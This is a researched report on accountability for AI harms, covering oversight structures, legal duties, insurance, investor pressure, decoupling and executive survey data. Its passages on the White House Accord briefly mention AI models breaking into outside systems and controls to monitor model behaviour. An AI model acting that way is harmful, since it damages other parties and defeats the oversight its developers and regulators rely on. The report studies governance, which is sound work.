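# Accountability mechanisms for AI harms: why organisations adopt them and how their effects are measured

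## What accountability for AI harm means and how its effects can be observed

Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In artificial intelligence (AI), the actors are mostly companies and public bodies that build or use AI systems. They answer for harm when, for example, a system injures someone, leaks private records or rejects good job applicants. Many of these organisations now have committees, audits, written assessments and incident procedures for this purpose. An outsider can often confirm that these mechanisms exist by reading a company's website, but it is much harder to find out whether they reduce harm.

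### Actor, forum and consequences

Many writers on AI have borrowed their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union. Bovens found the word too vague to establish whether EU bodies answered to anyone, so he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that receives the account. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treated this as a yes-or-no test, so an arrangement that lacks one of these elements may be useful but counts as something else, such as consultation or publicity.

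Suppose a chain of hardware shops buys a tool that scores CVs and passes only the highest scorers to a recruiter, and the tool rejects too many older applicants. The chain is accountable to an equality regulator if the regulator can make it explain the scores, question the explanation, find the chain at fault and fine it. Merely posting a statement about fair hiring on its website would not make the chain accountable, because the statement is addressed to nobody in particular and the chain faces no consequences if it is a bad one.

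Scholars disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences, since some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included them because the possibility of a penalty, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition would cover bodies like the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public authorities. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress, sometimes because a parliament acts on the findings. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and also holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun sees the sanction only as a means to better future conduct, so his model of the process ends with changes to the AI system.

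The actor can be hard to identify. In the hardware chain's case, a vendor trained the tool, a personnel manager chose the cut-off score, and a recruiter never looked at the rejected CVs. Bovens called this the problem of many hands, and suggested that a forum can hold to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, or each person for their own part. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adds that people can avoid accountability by blaming "the computer". Unlike the software, the chain and the vendor can owe people an explanation.

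Cooper and colleagues also argue that people harmed by faulty conduct, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Many of the structures organisations have set up leave them out. Any forum also needs standards for judging conduct, which *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, lists among five elements that must all be present. In the hardware chain's case, someone has to decide how many rejections of older applicants are "too many" before anyone can judge its conduct.

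### Responsibility, transparency and liability

Three related words are often used to mean accountability. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, distinguishes two of them. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, with or without moral weight, and liability generally refers to the adverse legal results of what someone did or failed to do. The OECD describes accountability more loosely than Bovens does. It expects organisations to keep their systems working properly and to demonstrate this, for instance through documentation, but it names no forum with power over them, so a company could go a long way towards meeting that expectation on its own.

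Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) argue in *Accountability in artificial intelligence* that accountability differs from moral responsibility because it involves questioning from outside. A developer may feel responsible for a bad outcome without answering to anyone, while a firm may have to answer for an outcome even if it is not morally to blame.

Transparency gives the forum information to examine. Bovens regarded it as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will examine it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 takes a similar view. It says that documents, disclosures and access to systems make independent evaluations possible, and that these evaluations then feed into consequences such as liability and regulation. If the hardware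 chain publishes its rejection rates by age but nobody has the job of reading them, accountability goes no further than disclosure.

Liability can require a company to explain very little about its conduct. Under an EU directive that member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injury to people even if it was not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The seller can therefore owe compensation without having to justify how it tested the product. The same rule does not cover money that the agent loses for its user, so a user who has lost savings needs another legal route. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were still divided in October 2026 over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI.

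### The main oversight structures

An oversight structure is a standing body, role or procedure that checks how an organisation builds or uses AI. Some are inside the organisation and some outside, and their power over the people who answer to them varies a good deal.

The board of directors is the highest forum inside a company, and it usually works through a risk or audit committee. Senior managers answer to the committee, and the board can withhold money, stop a product or dismiss the chief executive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains that boards supervise managers because managers could otherwise chase short-term performance and ignore risks.

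The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that model developers can sign, divides responsibility for risk below the board between two kinds of executive. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, makes the executives who run the risky business, such as a head of research or of product, responsible for managing risk. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run research or product development. These executives answer to the chief executive and the board, and can lose their posts. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, focuses on this division because it is the part of the Code's rules on responsibility that most needs clarifying.

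An internal review board, or ethics board, is a panel that examines projects. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) considers tasks that include overseeing model releases, reviewing how the company manages risk, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. Project teams answer to the panel. Its charter determines what happens after a bad review, such as whether the panel can refuse a release or only offer advice that managers are free to ignore.

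An impact assessment is a written analysis, normally made before an AI system is used, of whom the system may harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. The team behind the system writes it and answers to whoever has to approve it, who can demand changes or refuse permission. The approver is the forum in Bovens's scheme, so an assessment that nobody has to approve lacks one. The fit is slightly awkward because Bovens saw accountability as looking back on past conduct. But he allowed for ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for Brussels, and who may have to change it if the committee remains unconvinced.

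In an audit, staff or outsiders check a system or an organisation against stated criteria. Internal auditors examine managers' work but report to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) regards this reporting line as the basis of the auditors' independence, but warns that senior managers can still capture them. The board can order repairs after a bad report. An external auditor can refuse to certify the system, which hurts a company whose customers or regulators insist on a certificate.

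Outside evaluation is narrower. Specialists from another organisation test an AI model, usually for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have commissioned such tests from the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. At the end of 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that checks of this kind extended to how these companies run themselves. The developer gives its account to the evaluator, who normally cannot impose consequences and depends on publicity or on a stronger body that reads the results. Under the Code of Practice, that body is the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models. Signatories pass it any available evaluators' reports and must justify not using an independent evaluator. Bovens used the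 term "diagonal" for accountability to a watchdog that relies on another body's power.

A regulator has its own legal power. Companies answer to it through reports, inspections and replies to its questions, and it can typically fine them or suspend or ban a product. Under the Code, for example, a developer that learns that its model was involved in a person's death has ten days to send the AI Office a first report.

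A court judges the defendant's conduct by detailed legal standards, which is why Bovens considered legal accountability the least ambiguous type. It can award compensation, impose penalties or prohibit a practice. An injured person can often start a case without waiting for the company or a regulator to act, but only if they know they have something to complain about. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of North Carolina's AI rules, points out that a government agency can meet all its internal duties without the person affected ever learning that it used AI. An applicant rejected by the hardware chain's tool is in the same position if the letter says only that there were many strong candidates.

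### Four levels of effect

Bovens noted in 2007 that accountability had wide support but that hardly anyone had systematically compared its effects. Part of the difficulty is that saying accountability "works" can mean several things: that an oversight structure exists, that it operates, that it changes decisions, or that it reduces or repairs harm. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Suppose the hardware chain sets up a hiring committee and hires an auditor to check the tool once a year. The committee's charter, its member list and the auditor's contract are evidence that the structure exists, but not that the committee ever meets.

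Evidence that an accountability mechanism operates comes from records of what people did. The auditor's dated report compares how often the tool passes older and younger applicants with similar experience. The minutes record that the committee read the report and asked the personnel manager to explain the gap. Outsiders rarely see these documents, so the public record often supports only the claim that the mechanism exists.

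An audit affects decisions if it leads the vendor or the chain to do something differently. For example, the vendor might stop the tool from marking down people who left school long ago, or the chain might send borderline CVs to a recruiter. A change log entry dated after the audit is some evidence of an effect, but a memo citing the audit as the reason is stronger, because the vendor may have planned the update anyway. The absence of any change is harder to interpret because, as Bovens observed, actors often anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust beforehand. If a committee has never rejected a tool, it may not be scrutinising them properly, or managers may have learned not to submit bad ones.

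The oversight reduces harm if fewer qualified older people lose the chance of a job than would have without it. A better pass rate in the audit is not enough evidence of this, because a recruiter may still reject the same people at interview. The oversight repairs harm if the chain finds the applicants it wrongly rejected and gives them a fresh review or compensation. The evidence for repair is a list of these applicants and what each of them received.

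Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that the mere presence of human overseers does not ensure that risks fall and may create an illusion of control. Organisation scholars call it decoupling when a formal structure leaves daily work unchanged. Accountability can still be worthwhile when it does not reduce harm. Bovens also valued it as a check on power and as a chance for victims to voice their grievances, and a hearing can serve those purposes even if the number of injuries does not change.

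### Why an effect on harm is hard to see

The first obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the oversight. If the hardware chain hires more older people in the year after its first audit, the audit may be the cause. But the chain may also have opened new shops that year, run short of staff and lowered the cut-off score for everyone.

Comparing employers that have oversight with those that don't introduces a selection effect, which is a difference between the two groups that existed before the oversight did. Careful organisations tend to adopt oversight first. An employer that volunteers for an audit may already have trained recruiters and a cautious legal department, and would have treated older applicants better even without the audit. Researchers could then mistake the effect of these existing practices for an effect of the audit. The bias can also make oversight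 look less effective than it is, as when a company sets up a committee because a scandal has just exposed its bad record.

Oversight also reveals hidden harm. If the hardware chain tells applicants that a tool scored them and gives them an address for complaints, it will receive complaints where it had none before. A rise in recorded harm that comes only from looking harder is a detection effect. This effect makes the chain look worse than a competitor that uses the same tool and tells applicants nothing.

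*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing harm with exposure, meaning how much people use a system. Even a complete count of complaints would need this comparison, because a tool that screens far more CVs than last year can wrong more people while making fewer mistakes per applicant. The paper also notes that some harm is too diffuse or too private for anyone to report. For such harm, it recommends population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

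## Why companies and governments set up oversight

Organisations that adopt oversight may already differ from those that don't, and how much they differ depends partly on why they adopt it. Four explanations recur in research on organisations and in writing on AI policy: the law requires oversight, companies fear lawsuits and the loss of insurance cover, investors and customers ask for it, and organisations copy one another to look legitimate. Several can apply to the same company.

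### Legal duty

Organisations set up oversight in response to a law when breaking the law would probably cost them more than complying. If this is the main reason, we would expect them to set up oversight only where the law applies, mostly just before the deadline, and in the form the law specifies. We would also expect companies to slow down when legislators postpone the deadline.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of these laws. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" uses of AI, which include hiring, education, credit and policing. A company that develops such a system must look for risks and reduce them throughout the system's life, write down which managers and staff are responsible for what, and check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of these uses, the developer may do this check itself. An organisation that uses the system must assign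 trained people to oversee it and give them the authority to do so. Public bodies and some private ones, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. In the hardware chain's case, the vendor would have the developer's duties, and the chain would have to assign somebody competent to monitor the scores.

As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation postponed the date for the listed uses by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, has until August 2028. The duties stayed largely the same, and in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complained that the EU had only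 given itself more time. Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and since August 2025 the developers of the most powerful general models have had to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The European Parliament's research service expects the law to take full effect in 2028, according to its briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

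California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers far fewer organisations. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put their number at five to eight. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out its rules for testing models and for responding when they become dangerous. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, the framework must also describe the internal governance that puts these rules into practice. The company must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and send anyone who uses it monthly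 updates on the investigation.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and companies decide most of what they disclose. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, but legislators dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty to address opponents' concerns.

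New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened before it became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. The bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones; the final law allows $1 million and $3 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that an early requirement to use outside evaluators was also dropped after fierce opposition. In both states, a developer only has to disclose whether it used one. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which won approval in 2026.

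These laws can't explain why the first safety frameworks appeared. Twenty AI companies signed commitments on such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, well before SB 53 existed. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 and said it largely matched what the company already did. The laws better explain why companies keep their frameworks, because a covered company that abandons its framework in a bad year now breaks the law.

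The European postponement is a clearer test of companies' motives. It gave companies that were preparing only because of the law a reason to stop in the summer of 2026. A company that kept building its risk process at the same speed probably had another motive, although it may also have signed contracts it couldn't cancel.

### The White House Accord

Some companies have promised oversight that no law requires. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and should keep them from breaking into other people's systems. An internal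 team should check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the problems are fixed.

The accord has no penalties, and it had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The accord also does not define who may act as an assessor or what makes one independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, therefore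 expects companies to meet the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules for assessors.

One reason to sign such a document is to make a law less likely, or to influence what it contains. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and concluded that companies were cleaning up to head off regulation. The circumstances of the accord fit this account. It followed a run of AI safety failures, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, observed that it made self-regulation Washington's response to them while leaving room for later laws. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, summarised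 press reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the same lunch but did not sign.

It is unclear whether the accord will make companies do anything new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. A company whose auditor starts work in January might have hired one without the accord.

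### Lawsuits and insurance

A company that expects lawsuits has reason to prevent harm and to have proof that it took care. Both aims can lead to the same structure, such as a test of the hardware chain's tool on older applicants, but they produce different records. A written finding that the tool marks down older people helps engineers repair it, but it also helps the applicants' lawyers if the tool isn't repaired. A company that fears lawsuits is therefore likely to have outside law firms direct its reviews, so that the results stay confidential, and to use cautious wording in whatever it does write. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found this pattern in computer security. People they interviewed for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) described lawyers who ran the investigation after a data breach and told the investigators not to write a report.

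Company law also affects the form of oversight. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who made no good-faith effort to set up a way for the board to learn about critical risks. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. A board that creates an AI committee and keeps minutes gets some protection from such claims, even if the committee changes little.

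Insurance puts pressure on companies before any lawsuit. An insurer can exclude AI harm, charge more to cover it, or cover it only if the customer has certain controls. Exclusions and higher premiums make harm more expensive for the company, while conditional coverage specifies which controls it must build. If insurance drives adoption, oversight should appear around policy renewals, start in companies too small to absorb a large loss, and follow the insurer's checklist.

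Insurers have begun to exclude AI harm from their policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude it. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any claim involving actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Each insurer decides whether to add these clauses, so it is unclear from their introduction how many companies have lost cover.

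Other insurers sell cover that depends on testing. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began offering a policy that covers mistakes by chatbots and similar tools. It assesses the model first and pays if performance later falls well below the level it measured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance for AI agents to a certificate, AIUC-1. Desai describes a joint offering in which accountants combine an established security examination with this certificate, and testers test again every quarter.

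Experience in other insurance markets suggests that insurers' conditions work when the insurer can name a specific control and check it. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers refused applicants who did not protect their accounts with a second login step. Broader conduct has been harder to influence. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the directors' liability insurance market for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) and found that insurers did almost nothing to monitor or improve their customers' corporate governance. With AI, an insurer can verify that a chatbot passed a test much more easily than it can judge whether an ethics committee would oppose the head of product.

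### Investors and customers

Investors can question a company, vote against its directors or sell their shares, and customers can buy from someone else. Both usually judge the company from outside, so their pressure is likely to produce documents they can read, such as policies, reports and certificates. This pressure is likely to affect listed companies and suppliers to large businesses most, and to have little influence on AI that a company uses internally.

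The largest organised effort by investors is a coalition convened by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on their social effects. The coalition's members manage more than $11 trillion and have pressed technology companies on AI governance, transparency and human rights. The Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports on 200 of the most influential digital technology companies, none of which had provided evidence of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment covering the AI they develop, buy or use.

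That result counts against strong claims for investor pressure, but it covers only published assessments, and a company may have done one and kept it private. The $11 trillion is everything the investors manage, including holdings in companies that have nothing to do with AI, and they have not threatened to withdraw it all. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare companies that the coalition approached with similar ones it did not. Votes are more direct evidence of what shareholders want. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines failed, but its support of about 37% was large enough for a board to notice.

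Investors can also tolerate a lot of risk when they expect high returns. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects a company against later claims that it hid the danger, but doesn't require anyone to reduce that danger. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

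The argument that customer pressure leads organisations to adopt oversight rests mostly on predictions. Brookings suggests that start-ups may adopt the practices in SB 53 voluntarily as buyers and funders come to expect them. Desai, who sells assessments, claims that executives already choose AI vendors partly by who assessed them and what the assessor examined. This is plausible, but Desai has a commercial interest in the claim. Customer pressure is also inherently limited. The hardware chain wants its vendor's tool to be cheap and to avoid bad publicity, but the rejected applicants, who suffer the harm, are not the vendor's customers. A buyer may accept a certificate without asking whether it covers age discrimination.

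### Imitation and legitimacy

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike even when nobody can show that the shared form improves their work, so competition may not explain the similarity. Some of the pressure to conform comes from governments or other organisations they depend on, which overlaps with the explanations above. Managers who don't know what works also copy organisations that seem successful. Lawyers, auditors and risk managers add to the similarity because members of each profession learn similar methods and take them from one employer to the next.

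Companies are likely to copy one another's AI oversight, since nobody has settled which structures prevent harm. If they do, adoption should spread after a prominent company sets up oversight, and companies with different risks should end up with the same committees. The White House Accord partly fits this pattern. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, yet it agreed to the same four layers of oversight as OpenAI, and these closely resemble the way banks arrange internal control and audit. But all six companies signed the same document, so how each carries it out will be better evidence of whether they are copying.

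Governments also copy one another. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. To define which companies they cover, the US bills often use a computing threshold that their drafters took from a 2023 executive order. Legislators may have converged on these measures because they are sensible, but the measures are also safe choices for a state that wants to act on AI without being the first to try something.

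John Meyer and Brian Rowan had explained a few years earlier why copied structures may do so little. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that some formal structures become signs of a properly run organisation and bring it approval, money and protection from criticism, whether or not they help with the work. Often they get in the way of it. An organisation can resolve this conflict by letting its actual work differ from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It then avoids close inspection, which would reveal the gap, and measures activity instead of results. They observed that hospitals count patients treated rather than patients cured. An AI ethics board does the same if it reports how many projects it reviewed but never what happened to the people those projects affected.

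Decoupling can happen even when managers sincerely believe in the board they created, because they may still set release dates that leave it no time to do its work. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac measured decoupling by comparing companies' announced share buybacks with their actual purchases. Many companies carried out little or none of the plan. Decoupling was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board, which suggests that it depends on whether executives can do it without consequences. The comparison was possible because share purchases leave a public record, which is seldom true of committee deliberations.

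Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that an organisation may carry out a policy in full even though the policy does little to serve its purpose. Suppose the hardware chain's committee meets every month and checks every document, but none of the documents concerns who gets a job. The committee is then doing real work that has no effect on harm.

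Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed that courts can give employers credit for having compliance structures, whether or not those structures work. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and their personnel managers and lawyers came to equate having these with compliance. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four colleagues, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. At first judges only mentioned the compliance structures. Later they treated them as relevant, and eventually some inferred from their mere presence that the employer had not discriminated. This deference grew over the period and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little power.

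In this process, companies help write the standard by which others judge them. Something similar seems to have happened earlier in AI law, when legislatures turned developers' existing frameworks into legal duties. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further by giving a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through internal review while substantially following a recognised risk management framework. This usefully rewards companies for looking for violations, but it could also reward paperwork if courts accept the framework's existence as proof that the company followed it.

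### How symbolic structures gain power

Several scholars have replied that a structure adopted for show may not stay symbolic. An organisation that creates an office has to staff it, often with people who believe in its purpose and whose careers depend on its work. These staff collect records, make allies in other departments and quote the organisation's public promises back to its managers. Edelman herself recognised that symbolic offices could produce real change in this way.

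The best evidence comes again from equal opportunity. For *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly used data on 708 private employers from 1971 to 2002 to compare the share of women and Black people in management before and after each employer adopted a given programme. Diversity training and performance reviews for managers did little to raise those shares. The broadest gains followed measures that made somebody responsible, such as a committee, a dedicated member of staff or an affirmative action plan, and training worked better in companies that had them. The researchers could not assign programmes at random, so an employer that appointed staff may also have become keener on diversity at about that time. Even so, the results differed so much between measures that they contradict the view that all such structures are just for show.

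Enforcing accountability policies can change how people work, but it does not guarantee better work. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where teachers had long ignored formal accountability policies until a new principal began to enforce them. Daily practice then came into line with the policies, but the teachers found the change distressing and many turned against it.

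SB 53 gives outsiders some way to hold a large developer to its published framework, even if the developer meant it as publicity. The developer must follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. An employee who sees a skipped test can compare it with the public document and report the difference to the attorney general. The law's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens this, as does developers' freedom to write vague commitments that are hard to break, such as a promise to take "appropriate" steps.

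### Telling appearance from harm reduction

Companies and governments usually have mixed motives for setting up oversight, and their managers have good reason to describe those motives favourably. Researchers therefore have to look for behaviour that one motive would produce and another would not.

The timing of adoption can help show why organisations set up oversight. In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied when US cities adopted civil service reform. In states that did not compel it, city characteristics such as size and share of immigrants predicted early adoption, but not later adoption, when reform had become something a respectable city was expected to have. The same comparison is possible for AI. If the employers with the riskiest hiring tools were the first to commission audits, and later adopters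 had in common only that their rivals had audits, the later adopters were probably imitating their rivals.

Where a company places its oversight is also evidence of why it set it up. A company that wants to prevent harm will put its best reviewers on its most dangerous systems, including those it never shows to the public, while one that cares about its reputation will concentrate on famous products. California's emergency services office can notice the difference because developers must send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

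Effective oversight normally delays releases, changes designs and takes up engineers' time. Publicising a delay can improve a company's image, so delays it meant to keep private are better evidence that it wants to reduce harm. Its response to bad news is also evidence. A company that wants to reduce harm will give its auditor access to systems that might embarrass it, record more problems once it starts looking, and protect the employee who found them. If it wants to look careful instead, it will prefer a narrow scope and a clean report, and may find a reason to replace the auditor.

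Oversight set up to satisfy legislators, an insurer or investors should shrink when the legislators postpone a duty, the insurer drops a condition or the investors turn to another subject. Whether it does may be the strongest evidence of why an organisation adopted it. The accord's signatories will provide a small test in 2027. An auditor's contract dated December will show only that the company met the deadline. It will be more informative to learn whether the auditor could examine the incidents in which models broke into outside systems, whether the board committee saw the findings before anyone softened them, and whether the company keeps the auditor once the White House stops asking.

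## What executives report and what companies publish

Researchers can learn about a company's AI oversight by asking its executives or by reading what it publishes, and the two methods produce very different figures. In a 2026 survey of US executives, 98% said their company had a formal AI policy, and in a survey of European and Middle Eastern executives, 98% said someone at board level was responsible for AI risk. Researchers who reviewed public information on almost 3,000 companies found a board or committee overseeing AI at only 40%. Nearly all of these figures are about whether oversight exists, which is the lowest of the four levels of effect. A few are about whether it operates or changes decisions, but none compares harm with and without it.

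### The EY and IBM surveys

The *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), released in September 2026 by EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of those surveyed, 98% reported having a formal policy and 91% were testing or using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. About half of those testing or using agents had not updated their governance for the risks, and 26% admitted that they could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems, so they could not apply their policy to those agents.

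Almost half of the respondents (47%) said their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes them as people who know that this happened. The true share could be higher, since some of the others may not have heard about it. The figure also doesn't distinguish a company that skipped one review in three years from one that skips most of them. It is mixed evidence on the second level, whether oversight operates. The process did not delay these deployments, but it probably delays some, since managers have little reason to bypass a process that never does.

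In EY's survey, 92% of companies that put AI deployments through a formal review said it had found problems, and Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions. This is the clearest finding in either survey at the third level, changed decisions, but the 92% refers only to problems found. A problem could be anything from a missing signature to a hiring tool that rejects qualified people, and a company that found one problem in fifty reviews could also answer yes. Measuring how often reviews change decisions would require a count of the decisions changed.

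In the same survey, 36% said their company had had an AI incident with material negative effects. We can't infer from this whether policies prevent incidents, because only about four of the 202 respondents worked for a company without a policy, which is too few for a comparison.

For IBM's much larger survey, the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives between 14 and 24 September 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). They worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, reports that 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, including 26% with a dedicated AI committee. The rest may only have added a line to the duties of an existing audit committee.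 The figure is evidence that a structure exists, but not that anyone on the board has discussed an AI system.

Four in five of IBM's respondents said that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. IBM counted agent failures, exposed data, bad decisions by AI and security breaches. Incidents usually reach a board through a reporting procedure, so this result suggests that such procedures are in use. But the respondents were executives themselves, so some incidents may have counted only because they or their peers had heard about them.

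Of the organisations with such an incident, 40% changed an AI governance policy or framework in response, which is about a third of all the organisations in the survey. Nordqvist points out that an organisation that left its policy alone may still have trained its staff or repaired the software. A company can also rewrite its policy after an incident and leave the faulty system running. The 40% figure falls short of the third level because it counts changes to the rules about AI, and the decisions those rules govern may have stayed the same.

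IBM asked executives what they do when deployment gets ahead of governance, a question closer to actual decisions. 56% said they pressed ahead within agreed risk limits, while a third said they delayed deployment until their governance was ready. The phrase "within agreed risk limits" makes pressing ahead sound prudent. Reports on EY's survey use the blunter word "bypassed" for what may sometimes be the same conduct.

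Some of IBM's survey results support weaker conclusions than they seem to. When asked who was responsible for harm caused by AI agents, respondents most often named the chief information or technology officer, but only 17% gave that answer. This shows that companies assign the responsibility to different people. Gibson presents it as a lack of consensus, but each company could still have a clear answer of its own. In the EU, 41% said they were speeding up investment in governance ahead of the AI Act's high-risk duties, and another 35% said they were on schedule. If these answers are accurate, the postponement of those duties to December 2027 did not make most companies stop preparing, although budgets would be better evidence than what executives say.

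### How wording and sampling change the answers

EY and IBM both sell services that a company might buy after reading such results. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) is EY's own account of its survey, and McLain is a leader in the parts of the firm that sell assurance and advice on technology risk. IBM sells AI software and consulting. Both companies can benefit without inventing any answers, because the results that help sales most are that nearly every competitor has governance and that hardly anybody's is good enough, and both surveys found roughly that. The 92% figure for companies whose formal reviews found problems also helps a firm that sells formal reviews, though it may still be right, since new software usually has problems.

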